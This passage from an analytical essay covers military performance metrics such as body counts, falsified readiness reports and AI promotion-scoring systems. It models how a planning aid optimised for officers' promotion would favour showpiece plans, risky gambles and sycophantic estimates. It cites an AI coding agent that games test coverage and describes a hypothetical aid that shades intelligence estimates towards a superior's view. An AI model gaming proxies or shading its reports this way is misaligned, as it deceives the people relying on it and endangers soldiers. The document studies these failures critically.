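Kinnard became a political scientist, and in 1974 he surveyed the generals for his book *The War Managers*. According to *Post-War Truth Telling* (Jones, 2026), he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. About 111 of them (64 percent) completed it. Of those, 61 percent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio a misleading way to estimate progress. One general wrote that the false reporting was "a blot on the honor of the Army". *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) cites Kinnard's finding that only 2 percent of the commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success.

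These men had run the system they were criticising, which makes their answers more credible, but they were looking back on a war that had gone badly and may have been glad to blame the statistics. Their answers are about whether the counts were accurate and useful, and don't show that inflating a count got anyone promoted.

The U.S. Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970) comes closer to showing a link with careers. The Army's chief of staff ordered the study that April, and the college questioned 450 officers and reported within about ten weeks. The officers repeatedly described the same kind of ambitious commander, who held the job only briefly, was "engulfed in producing statistical results" and feared personal failure. Many felt that the Army rewarded short-term signs of success. The study concluded that officers who wanted to behave better found it hard to, because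 they needed results to stay competitive for advancement. One of its 31 recommendations was to remove statistical competition within organisations wherever possible.

The college admitted that many of the 450 officers in its study were closer to an elite than to a cross-section. The study also measured what officers believed about the Army, not how promotion boards had made their choices. But officers of every grade gave much the same account.

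The War on the Rocks article is less critical of the counts. It says that artillery and bombing, for which estimates were more conservative, accounted for more of the counted dead than small infantry patrols did, and that the overall estimates were probably no more than 15 or 20 percent off. This is compatible with Kinnard's survey, because a small error in the total can hide a larger one in the patrols' reports. Suppose that artillery and bombs kill 60 enemy soldiers, which the staff count correctly, and infantry patrols kill 40, which they report as 60. The total is 20 percent too high, but the patrols' figure is 50 percent too high. A colonel's standing depends on the colonel's own count, so such an error can greatly affect a career even if it has little effect on the national total.

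Units can raise a body count by inflating their reports, but also by killing more people, including noncombatants. Type Investigations (2008) interviewed officers and enlisted men of the Ninth Division about Operation Speedy Express, a campaign in the Mekong Delta. It blames the slaughter of civilians there on command policies that turned large areas into free-fire zones in pursuit of a high body count.

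Some evidence suggests that careers still depended on real performance. Wagstaff (2017), in *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates*, tested whether combat performance predicted the demotion of American commanders, and concluded that leaders in Vietnam could assess their subordinates effectively. But that evidence concerns the removal of poor commanders, and an army can identify failures fairly well while still rewarding the wrong things among everyone else.

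Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, applies the lesson of the body count to COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts courses of action. He worries that planners will rely too much on whatever they can count.

### False reports in the modern Army

In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) found that officers still sent their superiors reports they knew were untrue. Wong and Gerras, both retired Army officers at the War College, held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Many first insisted that they had never filed a false report, but after about twenty minutes they usually began talking about "fudging" or "checking the box".

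The main cause was that the Army demanded more than anyone could do. A 2002 study had found that company commanders were supposed to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Units could seldom admit failure, so they reported success. One captain recalled that a squad of nine would send its smartest soldier to take an online course nine times, so that everybody had a certificate.

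Career pressure made this worse. Wong and Gerras call careerism a "catalyst for dishonesty", and one officer described the fear of being the only company commander who truthfully reported 85 percent. The example closest to the promotion case is American officers' ratings of the readiness of partner forces overseas. According to one colonel, the ratings fell to red when a new American commander arrived and rose to green as that commander prepared to leave, a pattern that would make almost any tour look like a success.

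Wong and Gerras report conversations, so they can't say how common false reporting was. Most of the excuses they heard were about pointless requirements or looking after soldiers. One captain admitted to falsifying a brain-injury report so that his unit could keep a lieutenant it needed during a handover, a motive with no obvious link to promotion. Wong and Gerras suspect that excuses like these also hide the motives of people who lie to advance themselves.

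The people who receive such reports often know to discount them. "Nobody believes the data," one officer on the Army staff said. A model trained on the same data would fit the false entries as if they were accurate, unless its engineers identified and corrected them.

Some of the false entries concern evaluations themselves. Raters are supposed to counsel their subordinates every quarter, but officers routinely invent dates for sessions that never took place. One promotion board found that raters had overstated sergeants' heights to keep the sergeants within the weight limits, which depend on height.

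### Software that learns from careers

The Army already trains software on evaluation reports. DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations for battalion commander* describes a model that helps choose which officers to invite to the Command Assessment Program, where they compete to command a battalion. Senior officers used to travel to Fort Knox to read the files, which took up to eight weeks.

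The model uses three parts of each report: the senior rater's written comments, the box the senior rater ticks to rank the officer, and the box the immediate rater ticks. A rater can put no more than 49 percent of officers in the top box. The developers used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, because they could inspect how it reached a score. They trained it on about 300,000 past evaluations. The Army ran the model on a Thursday night, had the officers' branches check the resulting list the next morning, and sent an approved list to the general by about 2 pm. Army leaders made a little more than a dozen substitutions.

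The model scored 96.4 percent of evaluations to within half a point of a human-generated score. It is hard to tell how good that is, because DefenseScoop doesn't give the scale, and half a point is a much larger error out of 5 than out of 100. The figure measures agreement with human reviewers, not whether the officers at the top of the list went on to command their battalions well.

In one year, the algorithm left military intelligence officers off the list because of the wording their branch used in evaluation reports. Human reviewers had to invite more than 30 officers it had missed, according to Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to 'augment' selection process*. The model had apparently learned the phrases that usually went with high scores, and the intelligence branch expressed praise differently. A missing branch is easy to notice, but the reviewers might not have noticed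 if the algorithm had ranked each intelligence officer a few places too low.

Human Resources Command is now testing automated screening on promotion boards for sergeants. The command says it needs further authority from Congress before using the screening for officer promotions.

The research organisation RAND built a system for the Air Force that predicts promotion directly. *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?* (Schulker, Lim and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version and explains that such a model needs a large sample of written performance reports and labels showing which reports indicate the best performance. In *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024) then used the text of reports to predict promotion to lieutenant colonel and colonel.

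The simplest version of the method breaks each report into terms, records which terms appear, and fits a model to past boards' decisions. A phrase like "best of my eight majors" might raise an officer's score, and a lukewarm one might lower it. Such models predicted promotion about as well as deep learning did, and expert raters recognised the phrases the models relied on. So the wording that goes with promotion is regular enough for fairly basic software to find.

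Hyde, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers*, extended the system to enlisted personnel and got the best predictions by combining the text with administrative records. They recommend putting it into use and exploring whether it could give automated feedback to the people it scores, which would make it more like an adviser, though on careers.

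Predicting promotion accurately is different from recognising good work. In *Six Million Dollar Men*, Yanofsky (2019), a Navy helicopter pilot who had worked on personnel policy, argues that the services define success as remaining promotable. Commanders avoid "wasting" a top mark on someone who isn't moving up, and may give one to the most senior person leaving the unit. Certain jobs also count for more because people who held them before were promoted, so the services put their most promotable officers in those jobs, and the pattern repeats. Yanofsky concludes that no existing database could teach a model what good performance looks like. This may be too sweeping, and he says that some evaluations do reflect performance. But a model that predicts promotion will learn from the favoured jobs and rationed top marks along with whatever real merit the files contain.

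A single non-commissioned officer built VECTOR on Army Vantage, an official data platform made by Palantir, without the Army's approval. A message that circulated among soldiers in early 2026 advertised it as a tool for drafting evaluation reports and preparing for promotion boards, and said it analysed historical board data to show soldiers how they compared with their peers. The Army suspended it within days for a compliance review, according to DefenseScoop's *Meet VECTOR*.

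An Army spokesperson denied that VECTOR had access to historical or sensitive data, so the message may have greatly overstated what the tool could do. Demand for such a tool is easier to establish. A first sergeant told DefenseScoop that it would be naive to think that officers and sergeants weren't already using AI to help write evaluations.

The Army's algorithm and RAND's system assess people from their files, and VECTOR, as advertised, would have helped soldiers write evaluations and prepare for boards. None of these tools advises on operations. For a planning aid to optimise for promotion, career data or career motives would have to get into software that recommends plans. This could happen in at least four ways, though none has been documented in an operational aid.

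### Copying officers who rose

Suppose developers want an aid to plan like a good battalion commander. They could train a model on commanders' past decisions to predict what a commander would do in each situation. The simplest way to select good commanders is to keep only the officers who were later promoted to colonel.

To optimise promotion, an aid would need a record of each situation, the plan the commander chose, and a link to the commander's personnel file. The personnel data exist, since RAND has already matched reports to promotions. Planning software could record the plans as commanders chose them. It is conjecture that someone would link those records to the personnel data.

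Selecting officers in this way can reverse the advice. In a hypothetical group of 100 former commanders, each faced a close call between attacking at once and waiting two days for better reconnaissance. Forty later made colonel, and 24 of those 40 had attacked. Of the other 60, only 20 had attacked. A model that learns from all 100 commanders recommends waiting, because 56 of them waited, but a model that learns only from the 40 who made colonel recommends attacking, because 60 percent of them attacked.

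The officers who attacked may have been promoted because they were better commanders, or because raters noticed an attack and overlooked a sensible delay. Or, as with Yanofsky's favoured jobs, the Army may have put its most promotable officers in the units that got the attacking missions. The model would give the same advice in each case, because it has no information about why those officers were promoted.

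A single decision probably has little effect on whether someone makes colonel, so real differences would usually be much smaller than in this example. Distinguishing an attack rate of 55 percent from one of 50 percent by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 1,600 officers in each group, all facing comparable choices, and few armies could assemble such a sample. An aid trained on a few dozen careers would learn a lot of random noise along with any preference that really helped people get promoted. This would be a crude way to build a promotion aid, which the developers in this example were not trying to do.

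### Using ratings to label good decisions

Developers could train an aid on decisions labelled good or bad instead of having it copy selected officers. Because the right answers are not known, they may be tempted to take the labels from evaluation reports. Armed forces already write these reports in large numbers, and models such as the Army's can easily turn them into scores.

The training data would be plans and the marks of the officers who made them. It is documented that developers train models on ratings to assess officers, but using the same ratings to assess the officers' plans is conjecture. It would also work badly, in a way that engineers ought to notice, because each report covers many months of work. If a commander makes 95 sound planning decisions and 5 poor ones in that time and gets a top mark, all 100 are labelled "good".

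The limit on top marks causes another error. A senior rater with ten officers can put only four of them in the top box, because the share must stay below 50 percent. If all ten did equally well, six officers' decisions would still get a lower label. Training would then fit the model to whatever distinguishes the four from the six, which might be something the senior rater happened to like.

Having senior officers mark individual plans during exercises would be more practical, because the marks would come quickly and each would apply to one plan. The planning trial at Nellis produced ratings of roughly this kind, although nothing suggests that anyone used them for training. Marks from experienced officers could be very good labels. They would become a promotion metric only to the extent that the officers rewarded the same things when marking plans as when writing reports on their subordinates.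 For example, a colonel might prefer bold plans and like subordinates who propose them. If that colonel both marks the exercise and writes the reports, an aid that learns to produce plans the colonel marks highly also learns to advance careers under that colonel.

### Tuning on the approval of ambitious users

An aid could also learn from its own users. Developers commonly tune chatbots on signs of approval, such as a thumbs-up, and they could tune a planning aid on records of which drafts its operators accept, edit or throw away. If some operators approve drafts partly because those drafts will look good to a superior, the records will reflect their career interests, even without any personnel files.

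The partner-force ratings that Wong and Gerras describe show how this might happen. Suppose an aid drafts a red or green readiness rating for each partner unit, and half the units deserve each colour. American commanders who have just arrived accept 80 percent of red drafts and 40 percent of green ones, while those about to leave accept 40 percent of red drafts and 80 percent of green ones. If the aid rates every unit accurately, commanders accept 60 percent of its drafts in both periods. If it gives every unit red for new arrivals and green for those about to leave, they accept 80 percent. Training on acceptance would push the aid towards basing its ratings on where commanders are in their tours, and the engineers would see user satisfaction rise by 20 percentage points.

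Officers' own accounts document the habit of adjusting ratings to the stage of a tour. Operators would probably approve an aid's drafts for the same reasons, though this is an inference. It is not publicly known whether any armed force tunes a fielded planning aid on its operators' approval.

This seems the most likely of the four ways, because nobody has to intend it or even know how promotion works. But its effects would probably be uneven. The officers who talked to Wong and Gerras took more care over some reports than others. One said that reports of troops in contact with the enemy and requests to evacuate casualties were timely and accurate, because everyone understood what they were for. An operator who sees a readiness slide as paperwork may accept any convenient colour but check a plan for a night crossing line by line. Approval would then distort the aid's routine assessments first.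 Those assessments can still affect operations, since a later commander might send a partner unit into battle because it is recorded as ready.

### A deliberate choice by a designer or buyer

Someone could also build a promotion aid on purpose, from a planner, a language model and a scorer like those the Army and RAND have built. The planner drafts three ways to cross a river. For each, the language model writes the evaluation report that the commander would probably earn, and the scorer estimates the chance of promotion from that report. If the estimates are 50, 55 and 62 percent, the aid lists the 62 percent option first.

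Training the scorer takes a large set of evaluation reports and the resulting promotion decisions. Personnel commands have these, and RAND's results suggest that the modelling would not be difficult. The weak part is predicting each plan's outcome. Few models of operations are validated well enough for that, so the imagined reports might bear little resemblance to the real ones. The scorer would also be applied to text unlike its training data, and the Army's trouble with intelligence officers shows how much a difference in wording can matter. Such an aid might be bad at getting anyone promoted and still push commanders towards worse plans.

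A buyer might specify something similar without meaning any harm. A headquarters could ask a contractor for an aid that advises "as our most successful commanders would". The contractor then has to decide which commanders were successful, and can do so quickly from promotion records. The contractor has chosen the metric deliberately, but the person who signs the contract may never realise that anyone chose it.

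Any claim that someone has combined these parts for planning is conjecture, though a designer who did so might well hide it. But one soldier was able to put VECTOR, a career tool, on the Army's official Vantage platform without approval, because basic access required only a military identity card and a cyber awareness certificate. VECTOR was also easy to find, because a message promoting it was going around the Army. A commander whose planning aid seemed to help with promotion would have much less reason to tell other officers about it, since they would be competing for the same places.

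## What would an aid tuned for promotion recommend?

In this hypothetical example, a battalion has to keep a road open through a contested district. The battalion commander's rater, the colonel who leads the brigade, will write an evaluation report in three months. A planning aid drafts courses of action and ranks them by how much each would help the commander in that report. The numbers are invented and show only which way the advice would lean under the stated assumptions, not how strongly a real aid would lean.

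Suppose the software can draft 100 workable plans, each with two scores. A plan's mission value is how well it would keep the road open, and its promotion value is how much it would improve the report. Both scores follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve), so the average plan scores 0, about two-thirds of plans score between −1 and 1, and about one in 44 scores above 2.

### A weak link between promotion and the mission

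Good plans often impress raters, so suppose promotion value and mission value have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The highest of 100 scores on this bell curve averages about 2.5, so the plan with the highest promotion value has an expected mission value of about 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75. An aid that ranked the same plans by mission value would pick one with a mission value of about 2.5 on average.

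The promotion aid therefore loses 70 percent of the available benefit, and about 22 percent of the time its first choice is worse than the average plan. On average, it still does better than a random choice, whose average benefit is 0. If the alternative is a single plan sketched by an exhausted staff, the aid helps both the mission and the commander.

The aid's recommendations get worse when some plans gain visibility by harming the mission. For example, one of the 100 plans could instead be a showpiece, an air assault in front of cameras on a hilltop headquarters that the enemy has mostly abandoned. It takes two companies off the road for a week, and has a promotion value of 3 and a mission value of −1. Across all 100 plans, the correlation between the two values falls only from 0.30 to about 0.26, so an engineer checking the proxy would see little wrong. But the showpiece has the highest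 promotion value about 87 percent of the time, so the expected mission value of the aid's first choice falls from 0.75 to −0.75.

The damage depends on how many of the 100 plans the aid or the staff drafts. The table gives the expected mission value of the top-ranked plan if the drafts are chosen at random from the 100.

| Plans drafted | Ranked by mission value | Ranked by promotion value | Ranked by promotion value, with the showpiece among the 100 |
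|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

A staff with time to consider three of the 100 plans would rarely find the showpiece, so even a thoroughly careerist staff would do limited harm. Software that works through all 100 finds it every time. Officials praise planning software for its speed, which is an advantage when the ranking is right but here makes the advice worse than a random pick.

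### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. They find that whether pursuing the measure is merely useless or does harm depends on how often very large discrepancies occur.

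If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, the link between measure and goal fades very slowly among the top scorers. The 100 ordinary plans behave this way. If huge discrepancies are much more common than in a bell curve (a "heavy tail"), the top of the list can fill up with options that rank high because of their discrepancies, and pushing the measure further then damages the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of the law. Their rough guide for heavy tails is that, with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, it is unwise to select more narrowly than the top half of the options. Selecting the top 1 percent, such as one plan from 100, would need a correlation of 0.99995.

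Nobody has measured how a commander's plans affect evaluation reports, so it is unknown whether the tail is heavy. It seems likely to be, because a single rescue, scandal or visit from a general can outweigh a year of routine work in a rater's memory. Most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's proofs also assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and a showpiece breaks that assumption because it gains visibility by taking troops off the road. They show that without the assumption the harm can in principle be unlimited. A follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), defines the possible outcomes without assuming independence.

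*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish. One of them, *regressional* Goodhart, is the drop from 2.5 to 0.75, which happens simply because the proxy is imperfect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking basketball players on height alone, and regards it as the easiest kind to overcome, since a statistician who knows how weak the link is between the proxy and the goal can adjust for it. But multiplying every promotion value by 0.3 only gives the colonel a more accurate forecast and leaves the plans in the same order, because changing the order takes separate information about the mission.

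In *extremal* Goodhart, the usual relationship between a measure and its goal breaks down at extreme values. *Embedded Agency* considers this kind harder to foresee, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as its search gets more powerful. Software developers already run into it. In an example from *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), an AI coding agent told to maximise test coverage writes tests that run a program's lines without testing its logic.

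In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that informative answers tend to be long, but a model rewarded for length produces longer answers that are no better. Likewise, officers who understand their district may both plan well and brief crisply. An aid that polishes the briefing slides would earn the commander higher marks without improving anyone's understanding of the district.

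In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone deliberately games the proxy. For example, a company commander who notices that the aid favours plans built around "high-tempo" companies could start reporting a higher tempo.

### Gambling and caution near a promotion threshold

Even a perfect measure can produce bad advice when promotion depends on a cut-off. The US Army's system has something close to a cut-off. Captain Nathaniel Fairbank explains in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that promotion to major typically requires at least three "Most Qualified" ratings, the top mark, which senior raters can give only in limited numbers.

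Suppose the report now records the mission result exactly, with no showpieces, and the battalion commander is promoted if the result exceeds 1. A commander with a middling record has two plans to choose from. The safe plan has an average result of 0.5 and varies little (a standard deviation of 0.3), so it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding 1. The gamble averages 0 but varies much more (a standard deviation of 2), so its chance is 31 percent. The aid recommends the gamble, even though it is worse for the mission on average and has a 16 percent chance of a disastrous result below −2, which is almost impossible under the safe plan.

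An officer in the same post with a stronger battalion might have to choose between two plans. The safe plan averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and clears the threshold 95 percent of the time. The bold plan averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and clears it 69 percent of the time. The aid recommends the safe plan, so its choice again has the lower average result for the mission.

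Many generals would also choose a reliable 1.5 over an erratic 2, and they might be right. But the aid recommends the safe plan because it is more likely to clear the promotion threshold. If the Army raised that threshold from 1 to 2.5, the stronger officer's safe plan would almost never clear it, while the bold plan would clear it 40 percent of the time. The aid would then recommend the bold plan, although nothing about the enemy, the road or the battalion had changed.

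People in contests do behave somewhat like this. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at major championships between 1990 and 2006. Lifters must announce each weight before they attempt it, so the records show how much risk they meant to take as well as whether they succeeded. Those in sixth place announced 1.8 kg more than they would have in first place, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The extra risk shrank further down the ranking, where lifters were too far behind to gain much from a gamble, and disappeared beyond 17th place.

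Fund managers fit the pattern less well. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) found that funds leading at mid-year cut their risk relative to funds in the middle, as expected, but trailing funds cut theirs by nearly as much. The paper suggests that managers of trailing funds may have feared dismissal.

Armies also dismiss commanders. If a result below −1 gets the battalion commander dismissed, the gamble carries a 31 percent chance of dismissal and a 31 percent chance of promotion. An aid that counted a promotion as +1 and a dismissal as −1 would score the gamble at 0 and the safe plan at 0.05, so it would recommend the safe plan. An aid trained only on a list of who made colonel would recommend the gamble, because the list doesn't distinguish officers who were dismissed from those who narrowly missed selection. A recommendation that puts soldiers' lives at risk could therefore depend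 on how a programmer coded one field in a personnel file.

The best wartime evidence comes from German fighter pilots in the Second World War. In *Killer Incentives*, Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues (2022) studied how pilots responded when the armed forces' daily bulletin praised a former squadron mate by name. Their average monthly victories rose from 0.7 to 1.4, and their monthly death rate rose from 2.7 to more than 4.1 percent. The researchers credit personal rivalry more than career prospects, since praise for an old comrade hurt a pilot's pride without much affecting his chances of advancement. Still, competition for standing changed how much risk trained officers took in combat. In an earlier version of the paper, Ager, Bursztyn and Voth reported that the best pilots shot down more aircraft without dying more often, while average pilots gained only a few victories and died at a significantly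 higher rate. Unlike these pilots, a battalion commander mostly risks other people's lives.

If every battalion commander had such an aid, their average chance of promotion would stay the same, because the number of colonels' posts is fixed. Their battalions, however, would carry out riskier plans. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020), a theoretical study of selection contests, has a comparable result. When internal candidates for a post already compete fiercely, letting in outsiders increases risk-taking but does not improve the expected quality of the winner.

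### Agreeing with the rater

The rater often can't tell whether a subordinate's assessment is right. For example, nobody may ever learn how many enemy fighters were in an area. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows why subjective evaluation in such cases encourages people to agree with their superiors.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model, in which a boss needs an estimate of some number. An employee can produce a good estimate by working hard, and the boss already has a rougher one. If no better information will ever arrive, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close the answer comes to the boss's own estimate. An employee who has some idea of what the boss thinks will therefore shade the answer towards it. This happens even if the boss is not vain and is only trying to reward hard work.

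In the battalion example, suppose the colonel believes there are 200 fighters in the hills, while the aid's drone and radio data point to 300. If the two estimates are equally reliable, the best guess is 250. An aid tuned for promotion might report 220. The colonel takes this for an independent estimate, averages it with 200, and plans for 210. The colonel also feels more certain, because two sources now seem to agree.

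A colonel could undo the shading, but only after learning that it exists and how large it is. An aid could also be much better at shading than a human subordinate. A new battalion commander learns the colonel's opinions over months of meetings, but software with access to the brigade's files might infer them from old orders and marked-up drafts on the first day.

Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to avoid incentive pay altogether to keep workers honest, and that conformity tends to centralise decision-making. Centralisation would be awkward for an army that wants junior commanders to use their own judgement.

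Some of this bias needs no career motive. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser and a decision-maker who want nearly the same thing, except that the adviser gives no weight to the benefits of rejecting every proposal. The adviser may then push a project that looks better on its face even when both would be better off with another. For example, a battalion that wants to fight but might be kept in reserve could propose a conventional armoured attack to its colonel instead of a more promising night infiltration that is harder to explain. An aid that copied such proposals would look careerist even if it had not been tuned for promotion.

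Pleasing superiors appears to help careers, though the evidence comes from companies. *Set up for a Fall* (2018) reviews field studies that link ingratiation to better performance evaluations, higher pay and advancement. James Westphal and Ithai Stern found in studies of large firms that managers and directors who ingratiated themselves with the chief executive were more likely to be recommended for a seat on another company's board.

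### Work that no report records

The colonel can see how many patrols go out along the road, but not how carefully mechanics check the vehicles or whether replacements know their jobs. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyse workers who have some duties that are easier to measure than others. When a factory pays by the piece, workers make more pieces but let quality fall or neglect the machines, because they shift their attention to whatever earns money. Prendergast (1999), reviewing the field, notes that empirical work has since found this kind of shift.

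Suppose the battalion has 100 platoon-days to divide between patrols and upkeep, and the mission value of each is the square root of the days spent on it, so each added day contributes less than the one before. An even split yields a total value of about 14.1 (7.07 from each). An aid that scores only patrols puts all 100 days into them, so the colonel sees twice as many patrols, but the total value falls to 10, a loss of 29 percent.

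Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus, because the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's time. This works if people do most tasks decently without a bonus for each, but a decision aid chooses plans only by their score. If the score omits upkeep, the aid will schedule upkeep only where it happens to produce more patrols. Removing patrols from the score as well would leave the aid with no way to rank plans.

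Two of their other remedies carry over better. One, for cases where rewards don't work, is to restrict what the agent may do. For example, the brigade could reserve 40 platoon-days for upkeep before the aid begins planning and leave the remaining 60 for patrols. The other is to give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different people, for example by putting a maintenance officer in control of the workshop schedule.

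### Costs that arrive after the report

Vehicles that miss their servicing usually keep running for a while. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such neglect as a special case in which the unmeasured part of the job is the change in an asset's value. A worker with strong rewards for output will wear out equipment that belongs to someone else.

Suppose a hard-driving plan for the battalion skips servicing. It gains 2 points of mission value in the first three months and loses 3 to breakdowns in the next three. A steady plan gains 1 point in the first three months and loses nothing later. Over six months, the hard-driving plan nets −1 and the steady plan +1. But the report closes after three months, so the aid compares 2 with 1 and recommends the hard-driving plan.

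If the colonel's report were nine months away, the same aid would recommend the steady plan, because the breakdowns would happen within the period the report covers. Its advice would therefore get worse towards the end of each rating period and improve again at the start of the next. The red-to-green partner-force ratings in Wong and Gerras's study followed a similar cycle.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, ownership solves the problem because a worker who owns the machine pays for the wear. An officer can't own a battalion, but leaving commanders in post for longer would have a similar effect, as would a second evaluation a year after they leave. Either change would help only if the aid's training data also covered the longer period. Holmstrom and Milgrom had commercial firms in mind, and the size of such delayed harm in armies is an open question.

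### Why those who rise keep the metric

In *The Evil Genie*, Hoecherl, a US Air Force major, argues that bad metrics can last because the people who score well on them end up in charge. Hoecherl points out that organisations use the same metrics to run operations and to judge leaders. Officers with the best numbers are promoted, and once senior they are the least likely to question those numbers. Officers who notice what a metric misses, and act on it, get worse numbers and stay junior.

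His example is the Air Force's P-Ratings, which compare the people a unit has with the posts it is authorised to fill. A unit with 80 people for 100 posts scores 80 percent. If headquarters abolishes 15 of the empty posts, the score rises to 94 percent without anyone joining. Hoecherl watched highly educated colleagues, whose task was to improve readiness, recommend a freeze on new posts at struggling units so that those units' ratings could recover.

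Small advantages add up over a career. In a hypothetical generation of officers, half chase the metric and half question it. If 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second win each promotion, those who chase the metric make up 77 percent of the officers who remain after three promotions.

An aid tuned for promotion could reinforce this loop. The colonel who rates the battalion commander was promoted under the old metric. If developers retrain the aid on the plans of officers who later made colonel, the aid will have proposed some of those plans itself. An air assault on an empty hilltop might seem odd when the aid first suggests it, but ten years later raters might expect it of a promising commander.

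Hoecherl's account rests on reasoning and his own experience, and there is evidence against its bleakest version. The generals who answered Kinnard's survey had risen during the years of the body count, yet most of them said the counts were often inflated. So officers can rise under a bad metric and still recognize its flaws. But these generals said so anonymously and mostly too late to matter, which suggests that the loop discourages officers from speaking up about a bad metric more than it keeps them from noticing one.

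Under Hoecherl's "evil genie test", metrics need more work if someone can imagine a bad outcome that scores well or a good one that scores poorly. Promotion fails this test, as the showpiece demonstrates. Hoecherl also warns that a metric which matches good outcomes 80 percent of the time will bring disaster the other 20 percent. With an optimising aid, the share could be higher because plans that the metric overrates rise to the top of the list.

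### Armies that promote for loyalty

In the example so far, the colonel wants the road open. In some armed forces, though, promotion depends heavily on loyalty to a ruler or party. If loyalty were unrelated to military skill, the correlation between promotion value and mission value would be about 0, and the plan with the highest promotion value of the 100 would be, on average, no better for the mission than one picked at random. If rulers feared capable commanders as possible rivals, the correlation could be negative. At −0.3, the aid's first choice would have an expected mission value of −0.75, even without a showpiece.

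An aid tuned to promotion in such an army might favour plans the leadership had already endorsed, requests for permission before any unusual move, and victories the ruler could take credit for. Threshold effects would probably make its advice cautious, since a loyal officer keeps advancing as long as nothing embarrassing happens. The yes-man problem would be severe, because a report that contradicts the ruler's view could look disloyal.

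These are guesses from the models, not findings about any particular army. A regime that is losing a war also has strong reasons to start promoting people who can win it, which would raise the correlation. Those at the top might also know the aid's objective. A ruler who wants loyal commanders above all would be getting what he asked for, but the soldiers on the road wouldn't know about it.

### Does promotion track competence?

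A defender of the aid could reply that armies promote people for being good at their jobs. If selection boards mostly choose well, promotion is a fair summary of many qualities that are hard to measure separately, and an aid tuned to it would draw on decades of professional judgement. This argument deserves to be taken seriously because other measures, such as counts of patrols or enemy dead, are often worse.

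The best large-scale evidence on promotion comes from sales. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) used records of 38,843 sales workers, 1,553 of whom became managers, at 131 American firms. They tested a precise version of the Peter Principle, the old joke that people rise to their level of incompetence. In their version, firms promote the best current performers ahead of people who would make better managers.

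High sales raised the odds of promotion, but better salespeople tended to be worse managers, judged by how much they improved their subordinates' sales. NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018) summarizes an earlier version of the study, which covered 214 firms. In that version, a doubling of a worker's sales raised the chance of promotion by 14.3 percent of its usual level and was associated with a 7.5 percent fall in the sales of that person's subordinates after the promotion.

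A negative correlation alone could mislead, because a weak seller who still wins promotion presumably has other strengths. So Benson and colleagues also looked at people who became managers only because their firm happened to be promoting many staff that month. Among these borderline cases too, stronger sellers made worse managers, which means that firms were holding their best sellers to a lower standard. A policy aimed purely at choosing good managers would have raised average managerial quality by 30 percent.

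This evidence weakens the case for copying the plans of officers who rose, if the aim is to learn how good colonels think. But the promotion aid advises a battalion commander on the commander's present job, and these firms did reward people who were good at their present jobs, which is roughly what the defender claims. Benson and colleagues also allow that the firms may have had good reason to do this, because the hope of promotion makes everyone else sell harder.

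Sales are unusually easy to count, however, while success at keeping a road open is harder to measure. The study provides limited evidence about such qualities. Workers who had shared credit with many colleagues made better managers, but firms did not consistently promote them for it. Benson and colleagues suggest this may be because workers could easily fake collaboration by trading credits. If so, promotion depended on how hard a quality was to fake as well as how valuable it was, and much of a battalion commander's valuable work is easy to fake on paper.

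There is less evidence from the military. Wagstaff's study of Vietnam covers only the removal of poor commanders. A recent case about promotion involves the Army's AI Scholars, officers the Army sends to graduate school and then employs to build AI tools. In the Modern War Institute article, Fairbank, a former AI Scholar, reports that only four of the first seven scholars considered for on-time promotion to major were successful, compared with a normal rate of more than 80 percent.

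He calls the result predictable and not a statistical anomaly. With only seven people, it is hard to be so sure. If each had an 80 percent chance of success, four or fewer would succeed about 15 percent of the time. The board may also have had good reasons for its decisions, since being good at machine learning doesn't make someone good at leading soldiers. Thirteen more scholars were due to go before the next board in January 2026, which would give a better test.

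Fairbank's explanation of the mechanism is more persuasive than his numbers. The programme takes four years, and schooling and a required job bring the total to at least five and a half. Officers have only about four and a half years between becoming captain and facing the board. They receive no ratings while in graduate school. The scholars then all go to the same unit, where at most half can receive the top mark, however good they are. Equally able officers would fare better elsewhere. An aid trained on such records could correctly learn that technical work is bad for an officer's career, but advise commanders as though it were also bad for the Army.

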